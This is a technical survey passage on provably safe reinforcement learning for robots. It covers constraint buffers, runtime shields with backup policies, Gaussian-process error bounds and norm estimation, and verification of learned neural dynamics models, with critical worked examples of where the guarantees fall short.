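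Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, solve this by adding velocity to the buffer. Let y stand for Cs, with a limit of y_max. For relative degree 2, the buffer starts at y_min and contains only states that satisfy the speed limit

ẏ ≤ β(y_max − y), with β = ẏ_max/(y_max − y_min).

The permitted speed falls steadily from ẏ_max at the start of the buffer to zero at y_max. At every corner, the policy must achieve

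ÿ ≤ −2ε − βẏ,

where ε now limits the error of an affine model of the acceleration ÿ. The same argument from corners to buffer gives ÿ ≤ −βẏ at every state inside. It follows that ẏ + βy never increases. A system that enters the buffer below the speed limit therefore stays below it and cannot reach y_max.

The method needs a buffer longer than the car's braking distance. Suppose the car enters the buffer at 10 metres per second and can slow by at most 5 metres per second each second. Even with ε = 0, the condition requires a deceleration of 10β, so β can be at most 0.5 and the buffer must be at least 20 metres long. Full braking would stop the car in 10 metres. The method needs the extra distance because the speed limit must be a straight line for the buffer to have corners.

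For the pendulum, the new method can constrain the angle itself. The buffer runs from 0.1 to 0.2 radians with entry speeds of up to 1 radian per second, so β is 10. Sampling gave ε = 0.53. At the fastest corners, the angular acceleration must therefore be −11.06 or lower. If the policy meets the condition, a pole that reaches 0.1 radians at less than 1 radian per second never passes 0.2. In the published simulations, no POLICEd trajectory that entered the buffer crossed the limit, while some trajectories of an ordinary network did. The paper assumes that the trained policy meets the corner condition and does not report checking it.

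This guarantee holds only while the cart stays within 0.9 of the centre and its speed stays below 1. The theorem does not ensure that the cart stays within these limits. The policy itself may push the cart past them, because catching a falling pole means accelerating the cart in the direction of the fall.

The paper's other test was a simulated space shuttle landing. The shuttle starts at 500 feet, flying at 300 to 400 feet per second, and the policy controls its angle of attack. The buffer covers the last 50 feet and descent rates of up to 100 feet per second, so β is 2. At a height of 3 feet, the speed limit is 6 feet per second, which is slow enough for a soft landing. The POLICEd policy landed softly in the published simulations, while an ordinary network crashed.

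The theorem probably does not cover all of these landings. A shuttle that enters the buffer at 100 feet per second must decelerate at 200 feet per second squared, about six times the acceleration due to gravity. By the paper's equations, a shuttle flying at 400 feet per second can decelerate at only about 150 feet per second squared, so no policy can meet the condition there. A taller buffer would require less deceleration.

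### More than one forbidden region

POLICE handles a single region. If it is applied to two at once and the neurons have the same signs in both, the network is affine in both regions and everywhere between them. In a corridor with a buffer along each wall, the policy would then be affine across the whole corridor and might be unable to steer around obstacles.

*mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) avoids this by giving each region its own pattern of neuron signs. Adding constants is no longer enough, so the method also changes the weights. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, wx + b) with a positive w cannot be active on the interval from 0 to 1 and inactive from 2 to 3 for any b. The method added about 5 to 25% to the training time in the main experiments.

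The method makes the network exactly affine in each region, but it relies on penalties to keep the outputs within their limits. In a test that fitted a sine curve with limits on two intervals, the measured violation fell from 0.026 to 0.0008, so a safety proof would need a margin to cover the remaining violation. The experiments involved fitting curves and classifying points, and Ataei and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

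*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a backup policy instead of an affine buffer. It restricts each action so that the backup policy could still bring the system to a safe set, but in practice it enforces this only at a finite number of times along the backup trajectory.

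## Checking each action while the system runs

Training may fail to produce a policy that meets a safety condition, but a *shield* can make an unproven policy safe without retraining it. Whenever the policy proposes an action, a checker computes a region containing every state that could follow. If that region touches the forbidden one, a *backup policy*, usually a much simpler controller, takes over. The safety proof depends only on the checker and the backup policy, so the original policy can be any neural network, even an untrained one.

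A shield also has less to check than a proof made in advance, because it only has to deal with the current state and the obstacles actually present. As Bastani (2019) notes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, an advance proof must cover every starting state and every arrangement of obstacles.

### Why the backup must come first

Suppose the car approaching a wall chooses an action once a second, and its backup policy is full braking. At 10 metres per second it needs between 7.1 and 10 metres to stop, depending on the road. It is 25 metres from the wall, and the policy proposes to keep going at the same speed. After one second the car would be 15 metres away, and braking from there would stop it at least 5 metres short, so the shield allows the action. A second later, the policy again proposes to keep going. This would leave the car 5 metres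 from the wall, too close to stop, so the shield brakes instead. Braking is safe because the shield checked it from this position one second earlier.

A shield that checked only the next state would fail. With the car 15 metres from the wall, the shield would let the policy continue, because the car would still be 5 metres away one second later. By then, even the strongest braking would be too weak to prevent a crash, although every earlier action had passed the check.

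Bastani calls a state *recoverable* if the backup policy can take the system from there to an invariant set within N steps without entering the forbidden region. The shield allows an action only if the next state is recoverable. Safety then follows by induction:

1. The system starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable.
2. If the current state is recoverable and the shield allows the policy's action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just checked it.
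3. If the shield rejects the action, the backup policy moves the system one step along a path that is already known to be safe, or keeps it in the invariant set. The next state is again recoverable.

Every state the system reaches is therefore recoverable, which means it is outside the forbidden region. This guarantee holds indefinitely, although each check covers only the next N steps.

The argument holds only if there is a verified backup at the start. A car that starts 8 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second may be unable to stop in time, whatever the shield does. The backup must also end in an invariant set, because a plan that avoids the wall for two seconds but leaves the car moving doesn't rule out a crash in the third second.

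Bastani assumes known dynamics without noise, so the check simulates a single trajectory. In a cart-pole test, Bastani trained a policy on runs of 200 steps and then ran it for 1,000 steps. Almost none of the states it visited were safe, but with the shield all of them were.

### The Black-box Reachability-based Safety Layer

Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, built a shield for robots with unknown dynamics. Their Black-box Reachability-based Safety Layer (BRSL) checks a plan of several actions at once. At each time step, it does the following:

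1. It runs the policy forward to produce a plan. The policy needs sensor readings that do not exist yet, so an ensemble of neural networks predicts them. These networks train while the robot operates.
2. It encloses the states the robot could reach under the plan, using the nonlinear matrix-zonotope method described earlier and recordings made before deployment.
3. It tests whether any of these sets overlaps an obstacle. If one does, it adjusts the actions and tests again.
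4. If the sets are clear and the plan ends with the robot at rest, the robot carries out the plan's first action. If the search finds no such plan in time, the robot continues with its previous plan.

The induction works as before. The previous plan was safe and ended at rest, so the robot can always finish it and stay where it stops.

The overlap test in step 3 is a linear program. For two intervals, it finds the factor v by which both must be scaled about their centres so that they just touch. They overlap if v is at most 1. Suppose the robot could be anywhere from 4 to 6 metres along a corridor, and an obstacle occupies the stretch from 5.5 to 8.5 metres. The centres are 2 metres apart and the half-widths add up to 2.5 metres, so v = 2/2.5 = 0.8 and the sets overlap. The solver can also differentiate v with respect to each action, which shows how to change the plan. Here, moving the robot's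 set back by slightly more than 0.5 metres raises v above 1.

The guarantee depends on the enclosures, the overlap test and the requirement to end at rest. The ensemble and the derivatives affect only performance. If the ensemble predicts badly, the policy makes worse plans and BRSL has to adjust or reject more of them. If the derivatives point the wrong way, the search fails and the robot keeps its previous plan.

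Selim and colleagues assume that the noise stays within a known zonotope, that the robot can stop within a known number of steps, and that it senses stationary obstacles perfectly. The enclosures also need a valid Lipschitz constant and a valid covering radius. Three further gaps separate the theorem from a real robot:

- The proof relies on a stopped robot staying exactly where it is, but the model adds noise at every step. A drift of 1 centimetre per step, at ten steps per second, could add up to 6 metres in a minute.
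- The theorem assumes that every plan passes the test for ending at rest. The published pseudocode applies this test only to plans that first overlapped an obstacle, so it could accept a plan that ends with the robot moving towards a wall.
- BRSL checks positions only at each time step. The simulated quadrotor reached 7.9 metres per second, or 0.79 metres per step, so it could pass through a thin obstacle between two checks.

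### Four simulated robots

Selim and colleagues tested BRSL in four simulations. A wheeled robot (the Turtlebot) and a quadrotor had to reach random goals among random obstacles. A point mass earned the most reward by staying close to the edge of its permitted area. A six-rotor drone (the hexarotor) flew through checkpoints in wind. Each policy started untrained and learned with TD3.

The comparison included TD3 without a shield and three other safe-learning methods. RTS chooses from a small family of plans, SECAS corrects actions using a linear approximation of their effect on safety, and SAILR intervenes when an action's estimated risk is too high. The table gives collision rates in per cent and the average computing time per step for the hexarotor.

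| Method | Turtlebot | Quadrotor | Point mass | Hexarotor | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BRSL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| RTS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 291 |
| SECAS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 49 |
| SAILR | 7.3 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 14 | 68 |
| TD3 alone | 48 | 59 | 11.4 | 63 | 33 |

BRSL was the only method without a collision in all four tests, and it also earned the highest average reward in each. SECAS had no collisions in the first three tests but did in the fourth, which had wind, so passing some tests is weak evidence that a method will be safe in other conditions.

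BRSL's record is also closer to a test result than to a confirmed proof. Selim and colleagues recorded 500 time steps of random actions for each robot. They found this sufficient in practice and left a formal analysis to future work. Even if the point mass's position has no effect on its motion, the samples still have to cover two velocities and two accelerations. An even grid of 500 samples over those four dimensions would have fewer than five points per axis. The researchers also estimated the Lipschitz constants from these samples, and such estimates can be too low.

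### A backup policy supplied in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield that learns the dynamics while the policy trains. It uses Gaussian processes, which give each prediction a margin of uncertainty. The shield predicts what would happen if the system took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy for N steps, and it computes an ellipsoid around the likely states at each step. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last lies in the backup policy's invariant set.

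The method requires, beforehand, a linear backup policy, its invariant set, and limits on the disturbances and the size of the sensor noise. In the experiments, the invariant sets came from AROC, a toolbox that computes them from a system's equations, or from a linear approximation of the simulator. The people who prepared the backup therefore knew the dynamics, although the learning algorithm was not given them.

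The guarantee is probabilistic. If each check is wrong with probability at most 0.0001, the probability of leaving the safe set during a run of 1,000 steps is at most 0.1. The proof is the same induction, with the error probabilities added up. The guarantee also assumes that the learned model's uncertainty is accurate and that the predicted states follow a normal distribution.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the second assumption by sampling. In one obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of the 21 prediction steps failed a test for normality. They judged the distributions close enough to normal, but a guarantee of 99.99% depends on the extreme tails, where small departures from normality matter most. The ellipsoids are also smaller than the proof requires, because their size is calculated from the one-dimensional normal distribution. For a system with four state variables, an ellipsoid of the default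 size contains about 99.4% of the probability.

In ten simulated tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli's shielded policies had no violations at the end of training, though they had some early on, before the method's model became accurate. CPO, which limits violations on average, still had violations by then in eight of the ten tasks. Two shields that were given the exact dynamics also had none, but Goodall and Belardinelli removed the noise from the tasks when testing them.

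### A safety index instead of a backup policy

The implicit safe set algorithm needs no backup policy. Zhao, He and Liu designed it for robots that move in a plane among obstacles (*Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*). It requires a simulator that can predict the result of any action from the current state, but it doesn't require the simulator's equations.

It scores each state with a *safety index*, which works like a barrier certificate. In its simplest form, the index is

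φ = σ + d_min − d − kḋ,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, ḋ its rate of change, d_min the smallest permitted distance and σ a safety margin. States with φ ≤ 0 count as safe. The constant k must be large enough that some available action always keeps φ from rising once it reaches zero. For this form, k must be at least the top speed divided by the strongest braking the robot can always achieve.

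For the car, that is 10/5 = 2. With d_min and σ close to zero, a car driving at 10 metres per second must stay at least 20 metres from the wall, twice its longest braking distance. POLICEd RL also needed a 20-metre buffer, because both methods lower the permitted speed linearly as the car approaches the wall.

While the robot runs, the algorithm simulates each proposed action. If the action is unsafe, the algorithm searches outwards from it in several random directions, doubling its step until it finds a safe action. It then locates the boundary between safe and unsafe actions by repeatedly halving the gap between them, and picks the safe action closest to the original. If no direction works, it searches a steadily finer grid.

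Zhao and colleagues prove that a robot with known limits on its speed, acceleration and turning stays safe if it starts safe. The robot must be able to achieve every combination of acceleration and turning within those limits, there must be no noise, and only one obstacle may be critical at a time. The original proof also assumes that the time between actions is practically zero.

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the extended version, shows that this last assumption matters in practice, using a simulated robot that acts every 0.01 seconds. When the researchers chose its actions as if the interval were 0.00001 seconds, the index jumped to a large positive value. With the correct interval, it fell steadily below zero. The extended version proves safety for actual time steps by adding a margin for the distance the robot can cover in one step.

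In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, the algorithm had no violations and earned about 95% as much reward as other safe-learning methods. It also had no violations with a four-legged robot that has 12 control inputs. CPO and a similar method still had violations even when their permitted cost was set to zero.

However, the robot operated in the same simulator that checked its actions, so the predictions were perfect. A real robot may respond differently than the simulator predicts, and the proof does not account for any difference.

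### Unnecessary interventions

A loose enclosure makes a shield reject safe actions. Without a shield, the Turtlebot reached its goal in 42% of episodes and crashed in 48%. With BRSL, it never crashed and reached its goal in 57% of episodes, so the other 43% must have ended at the time limit.

A weak backup policy has a similar effect, because the learned policy can go only where the backup can recover. In one of Bastani's tests, the backup could balance the pole near an upright position but could not bring it back from farther away, so the cart hardly moved. In Goodall and Belardinelli's test on a simulated hopping robot, the robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps, but the shield overrode the learned policy with a linear backup policy at every step.

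A shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck, as Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) note in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield simulates the policy and its own corrections several steps ahead, then chooses the safe action with the best predicted outcome. It still checks every action, so a poor forecast cannot make the robot unsafe. They tested it only in grid worlds, where the robot moves between a finite number of squares.

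### Limited time to compute

A shield must finish its check before the robot needs the next action. If it runs out of time, it can treat the action as unsafe and use the backup, as Bastani suggests. This preserves the guarantee, but a slow check leaves the backup in control more often.

BRSL had 100 milliseconds per step. Its checks for the hexarotor took 72 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 35, so some probably came close to the limit or exceeded it. The theorem also assumes the calculation takes no time, but at its average speed of 3.8 metres per second, the hexarotor flies about 27 centimetres in 72 milliseconds. A real drone would have to plan from where it will be when the calculation ends.

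Goodall and Belardinelli's check took 1.7 seconds for the cart-pole with N = 20, and 6.5 seconds with N = 100. A simulation can be paused during the check, but a real pole could fall over in that time. Checking random trajectories instead would require about 46,000 of them for 99.99% safety per step, and even 5,000 took 36 seconds with N = 20. The implicit safe set algorithm spends about 98% of its computing time on the simulator. Searching in three directions instead of ten cut the time by 70%, but also reduced the reward by 26%.

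### Data from before deployment

BRSL computes its enclosures only from recordings made before deployment. It uses new data to train the policy and the ensemble, neither of which affects safety. Selim and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only while the old recordings represent the robot's current dynamics. For example, they recorded the hexarotor's data in wind, and recordings from still air might have given enclosures that were too small.

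If the car's recordings come from dry roads, its shield will assume a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second every second, and so will let the car come within 15 metres of the wall at 10 metres per second. On ice, where the brakes achieve only 3, the car needs 16.7 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 3 metres per second. By the time new measurements reveal the ice, the verified backup may no longer be able to stop the car before it reaches the wall.

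## Gaussian-process models that improve during operation

A shield that relies only on old recordings stays just as restrictive no matter how long the robot runs. A robot that learned its dynamics while running could rule out more models over time and so safely do more. Most research on this uses *Gaussian processes*, including Goodall and Belardinelli's shield.

In the thesis *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2018), Akametalu compares a robot that learns during operation to a learner driver, who drives slowly at first and less cautiously with experience. The engineer starts with a rough model and treats everything it leaves out, such as drag, as a disturbance with known limits. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control, then finds the states from which the robot can stay safe even under the worst disturbance within those limits. Akametalu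 uses Gaussian processes to model the disturbance from measurements, then updates the set of safe states using that model. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the examples have only two to four.

### A prediction and an error bound at every state

A Gaussian process starts from a *kernel* k(x, x′), a function that describes how closely the values at two states are related. In the examples here it is 1 when the states are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. After some measurements y, the prediction μ and standard deviation σ at any state x are

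μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + r²I)⁻¹y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + r²I)⁻¹k(x).

K contains the kernel values between the measured states, k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each measured state, and r describes the size of the noise. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them.

For a safety proof, the engineer needs a factor β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

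|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x)

at every state and after every update at once. This is stronger than the familiar rule that 95% of values lie within two standard deviations. That rule covers one state at a time and treats f as a random draw from the Gaussian process. Here f is fixed but unknown, and only the noise is random. Because the bound covers all states and updates together, the risk of error does not build up over a long run.

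One valid choice is

β = B + √(ln det(I + K/r²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The determinant grows as data is added, but σ usually shrinks fast enough to compensate. The formula assumes that extreme noise is no more likely than under a normal distribution of size r. For a system with n state variables, δ/n replaces δ.

B is an upper limit on the *norm* of f. Each kernel defines a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and gives every function in it a norm that reflects how large and how rough it is. For the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) on the whole number line, the squared norm is

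‖f‖² = ½∫(f(x)² + f′(x)²) dx,

so steep slopes make the norm larger.

### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart rests at position 0 on a rail, and a spring returns it there after every push. A push of strength u moves the cart f(u) metres, where f is unknown, and a wall stands 1 metre away. The engineer knows that f(0) = 0, uses the kernel above, and assumes that the norm of f is at most B = 1.25. If the measurements have no noise, β equals B.

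Before the first push, the prediction is 0 everywhere and σ(u) = √(1 − e^(−2u)). The cart cannot reach the wall if 1.25σ(u) is below 1, which holds for pushes up to 0.51. These pushes form the *pessimistic* safe set, because they are safe under every model that fits the data and the norm limit.

The engineer tries a push of 0.5, and the cart moves 0.2 metres. For a push that is stronger by d, the prediction is now 0.2e^(−d) and the standard deviation is √(1 − e^(−2d)). The highest possible position is

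0.2e^(−d) + 1.25√(1 − e^(−2d)),

which stays below 1 for d up to 0.31. One observation has therefore extended the pessimistic safe set from 0.51 to 0.81.

The *optimistic* safe set contains every push that is safe under at least one possible model. Here it contains all pushes, because the data do not rule out a cart that barely moves.

### Learning without resets

A moving robot does not automatically return to its starting point. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a system that learns from one continuous run. After each update, the method keeps every model that lies within β·σ of the current prediction and of all earlier ones, so the set of models can only shrink.

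They then apply the two kinds of safety to whole policies over a fixed number of steps. A policy is pessimistically safe if it respects the constraints and ends in a known safe set under every remaining model and all allowed noise. It is optimistically safe if it does this with a margin of ε under at least one remaining model.

The robot uses only pessimistically safe policies. As with a shield, it always has a plan that leads back to the safe set, but it can switch to another such plan along the way.

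The engineer must supply the first safe set. It has to be invariant under a known policy, and the robot must be able to move between any two states in it under every remaining model. For a drone, this might mean knowing how to hover and move slowly before learning to fly fast.

The robot also needs informative measurements, but it can't steer precisely to an uncertain state without knowing its own dynamics. Prajapat and colleagues therefore look for a pessimistically safe policy that would reach a very uncertain state under at least one remaining model. If the robot stays close to the predicted path, it takes a measurement near that state. If it strays far from the path, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, so the robot has already passed through an uncertain state.

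To guarantee a measurement with uncertainty of at least ε_c, the plan must aim for a higher uncertainty,

ε_d = ε_c + L_w(1 + q + … + q^(H−1))(ε_c + η), with q = L + L_w.

H is the number of planned steps, and η is the largest possible noise. L and L_w are Lipschitz constants for the closed loop and for the uncertainty. With L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and the 31 steps used in the experiments, ε_d is about 19ε_c + 18η. Raising L to 1.4 increases the coefficient of η to more than 57,000, so long plans are of little use for exploring a system that amplifies small errors.

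### Why exploration ends

Every round of exploration includes at least one measurement where the uncertainty is ε_c or more. Such measurements cannot continue forever, because each one also reduces the uncertainty at nearby states. The *information gain* γ_n is the most that the measurements from n rounds could reveal about f. Prajapat and colleagues assume that β_n²γ_n grows more slowly than n, which is true for many common kernels on a bounded region. The number of rounds is then at most the largest n for which

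n/(β_n²γ_n) ≤ C/ε_c²,

where C depends on the noise and the length of the plans.

They also prove a lower limit on the number of samples that any algorithm needs. They describe their method as close to optimal for the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions. But their upper limit contains log(1/ε) raised to the power 2n, while the lower limit contains it raised to the power n/2, where n is now the number of state variables. With six variables and ε = 0.01, the upper limit is nearly a million times the lower one, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

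When exploration ends, the robot may not have found every safe policy. For example, a motorcycle approaching a ditch might stop in time at low speed, fall in at medium speed, and clear the ditch at high speed. A learner that raises the speed gradually must stay below the dangerous range, so it may never discover that high speed is safe. The theorem therefore covers only policies that can change continuously into a known safe policy without becoming unsafe on the way. These policies must also keep a margin ε from the constraints, and noise limits how small that margin can be.

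### Results on a drone and a racing car

Exploring everything wastes time if the robot has only one task. Prajapat and colleagues' algorithm, SageDynX, stops exploring when the best reward possible under any model not yet ruled out is close to a reward it can guarantee.

They tested SageDynX on a simulated drone with six state variables, which had to follow a heart-shaped path, and a simulated racing car with four state variables. They compared it with a controller that did not learn and one that explored first and pursued the task afterwards. Over ten runs of each task, the total deviation from a controller that knew the true dynamics was about ten times smaller with SageDynX than with either alternative. Neither the drone nor the car violated a constraint. Planning took about 32 milliseconds per step for the car, which acted every 60 milliseconds.

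These runs do not confirm the guarantee, because they used a simplified version of the method. The program checked each plan against 15 randomly sampled models instead of every remaining model. In theory, this shortcut requires tighter constraints to cover the models between the samples, but the researchers left them out and adjusted the number of samples instead. Much of the form of the dynamics was also fixed before learning began, since the drone's model was a combination of 21 chosen functions with unknown weights, and the car's a combination of nine.

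*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many models, drawn before any measurements, are enough to include one close to the truth. For six state variables, B = 2 and 99% confidence, the formula requires at least 750,000 models. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. Their method provides only an average-cost guarantee.

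### Data cannot confirm the norm

All these guarantees depend on B. If the engineer with the cart had assumed B = 0.9, the predicted position would have stayed below 0.9 metres for every push, so all of them would have seemed safe before the first test. But if the true norm is 1.25, a push of 0.6 could send the cart as far as 1.04 metres, into the wall.

Measurements give only a lower limit on the norm. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that the Gaussian process's prediction has the smallest norm of all functions that pass through a set of noise-free measurements. For example, the earlier rule x′ = 0.5x has a norm of about 0.76 between −1 and 1 under the cart's kernel, but adding the narrow spike that all 201 samples missed raises the norm to about 60.

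In simple cases, physical knowledge can help limit the norm. For the cart's kernel, limits on f and its slope are enough. For smoother kernels, the norm also depends on higher derivatives, and for the squared exponential kernel it depends on derivatives of every order. Engineers rarely know limits on these. The choice of kernel can also determine whether the norm is finite. Between −1 and 1, the function |x| has a norm of about 1.53 under the cart's kernel, but an infinite norm under the next smoother kernel that Wenzel and colleagues tested, because |x| has a sharp corner at 0.

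### Hand-picked confidence factors

Many programs avoid the problem by setting β to a fixed number. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) cites published examples that used 2, 3 or 4. The formula above cannot give 2 or 3 at 99% confidence, because its second term alone is at least √(2 ln 100), or about 3.03.

One experiment tested the effect on SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying different settings. SafeOpt models performance as a Gaussian process and tries only settings where the error bound puts performance above a safety threshold. The experiment ran it 10,000 times on one function with a norm of 10.

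| Choice of β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---:|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated with the true norm, 10 | 0 |
| Calculated with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The calculated values were meant to keep the failure rate below 1%, but with the wrong norm the rate was above 13%, even though the program used a rigorous formula.

A separate test with β = 2 used 100 functions and 10,000 sets of measurements for each. On average, the error bound failed somewhere for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, so a fixed factor's success on one function is little evidence that it will work on another.

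Researchers hand-picked factors partly because older rigorous bounds were too loose to be useful. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, derived much tighter bounds that a program can calculate directly from the data. The 2024 paper uses such a bound in Real-β-SafeOpt, the version of SafeOpt that produced the run without violations. But Real-β-SafeOpt still needs B, and a very large B is impractical because the algorithm may then find no new setting it can prove safe.

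### Working without a known norm

LoSBO, the other remedy from Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, ensures safety using only a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise, instead of the norm. Suppose the cart's distance changes by at most 0.6 metres per unit of push, and the sensor is accurate to 0.05 metres. If the cart moves a measured 0.2 metres at a push of 0.5, every push up to 0.5 + (1 − 0.2 − 0.05)/0.6 = 1.75 is safe. The Gaussian process only helps choose which push to try next, so a badly chosen β can slow the search but not make it unsafe.

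If its assumptions are true, LoSBO's guarantee is certain, not just probable. But it lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will find the best setting it can safely reach. The engineer must also know the Lipschitz constant beforehand, since experiments to estimate it could be unsafe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving the constant from physics or a detailed simulation.

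In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm by generating 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and choosing a value near the top of their norms. The estimate was too low for two of 200 artificial test functions. They also used the method to tune a controller for a real pendulum, and all 30 trials were safe.

Tokmak and colleagues' proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions, which they acknowledge is a prior assumption about the unknown function. If the random functions rarely contain narrow spikes, the estimate will not account for one in the real system.

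Wenzel and colleagues instead measure how the norm of the prediction grows as the samples become denser, and extrapolate to infinitely many samples. The estimates were very accurate on functions with known norms. Wenzel and colleagues state that one version of the method always gave an upper bound in these tests, but for sin(2πx) it gave 4.49873 when the true norm was 4.49880. This small error shows that the estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound. The method also needs dense, noise-free samples from the whole region, so it suits an engineer who wants to replace a slow controller with a faster approximation, but not one whose robot could crash while collecting the samples.

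Recent work has also tightened the error bounds. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) narrows the error margin when the noise has a known limit. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) presents a bound for other kinds of noise. In a simulated control task, this bound gave a higher success rate than older bounds once many measurements were available.

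Safe methods based on such bounds still rely on a known or estimated norm, according to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026). For example, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and Vignola and colleagues both assume that the norm is known.

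## Proofs about a learned neural model of the dynamics

A Gaussian process gives an error bound at every state if the norm is known. A neural network trained to predict the next state gives no error bound, but its weights are known exactly, so a verification tool can treat it as a set of equations. The tool can combine the policy and the model into one network and enclose its possible outputs, much as earlier tools did for the ACAS Xu networks.

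Whether a proof about the learned model also holds for the machine depends on how large the model's prediction errors are and how they accumulate.

### Training a policy for verification

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) trains policies that a verifier can prove safe for a fixed number of steps, K. The dynamics model is a ReLU network. Joining K copies of the policy and the model end to end makes one deep network that maps a starting state to the state at step K. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds this state for all starting states in a box. The bounds are differentiable, so training can adjust the policy's weights to tighten them.

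The method works as follows:

1. Training begins with a short horizon and gradually lengthens it. The program rewards good performance and penalises both unsafe simulated runs and bounds that reach into the forbidden region. It also keeps a list of starting regions that were unsafe or nearly unsafe at earlier steps, because a change that helps at step 30 may cause a violation at step 10.
2. The program splits a long horizon into segments and uses the bounds from the end of one segment as the starting box for the next. For a quadrotor over 20 steps, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training on one region from 152 seconds to 20. However, a box loses the dependencies between variables.
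3. After training, the verifier checks all the starting states in small cells. The program groups the cells where the proof fails by the type of violation and fine-tunes a copy of the policy for each group. It repeats this until every starting state has a verified policy, which the machine looks up when it starts.

Wu and colleagues compared the result with five other safe-learning methods. The table shows for how many steps α,β-CROWN could verify every starting state.

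| System | State variables | Neurons in the dynamics model | Verified steps | Best other method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car keeping to its lane | 3 | 16 | 80 | 8 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 20 | 50 | 13 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 14 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 32 | 15 | 4 |

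The quadrotors' time step is 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps cover one second of flight and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. The other methods do not train their policies to be easy to verify, so their short horizons don't necessarily mean the policies are dangerous. In the lane-keeping task, all five stayed safe for 500 steps when started from at least 99.9% of the sampled states. They received rewards of 320 to 383, compared with 214 for the verified policy. In the other tasks, the verified policy's reward was similar to theirs.

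Fine-tuning extra policies mattered most for the three-dimensional quadrotor, where a single policy covered only 74.7% of the starting region. The researchers also sampled ten million starting states in each task and found no violation within 500 steps. For the quadrotors, 500 steps is ten seconds, far longer than the proof covers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a proof for K steps is clearly weaker than a proof of an invariant set.

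The proof assumes that the network matches the system exactly. In the planar quadrotor tasks, a network with 12 neurons approximates the equations of flight, and the narrowest obstacles are 0.1 units wide. If the model's position were wrong by 0.001 units per step, always in the same direction, the error after 50 steps could be half that width.

### A stability certificate for a quadrotor network

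Later work with neural dynamics also addresses the time limit. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 uses a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate the dynamics of a planar quadrotor. The network under test, which includes a controller and a *Lyapunov function* V, has only 275 parameters. Like a barrier certificate, V assigns a number to each state. This number is lowest at the target and must fall at every step until the system gets there. If V falls in this way wherever it is below some level c, the states where V is below c form an invariant set.

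Each of the benchmark's 80 problems covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, proving the property in 68 cases and finding a counterexample in 12. NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither completed any proofs. So even a very small model can be hard to verify. The proofs apply to the trained network, and extending them to a real quadrotor would still require a bound on the difference between the two.

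### Taylor models

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, made reachability analysis fast enough to use while a robot is moving. Their tool, DiffReach, can also help train the dynamics model, which Wu and colleagues kept fixed while training only the policy for verification.

DiffReach represents sets with *Taylor models*, the polynomials with error intervals mentioned earlier. A Taylor model of a function f over a given region consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the region.

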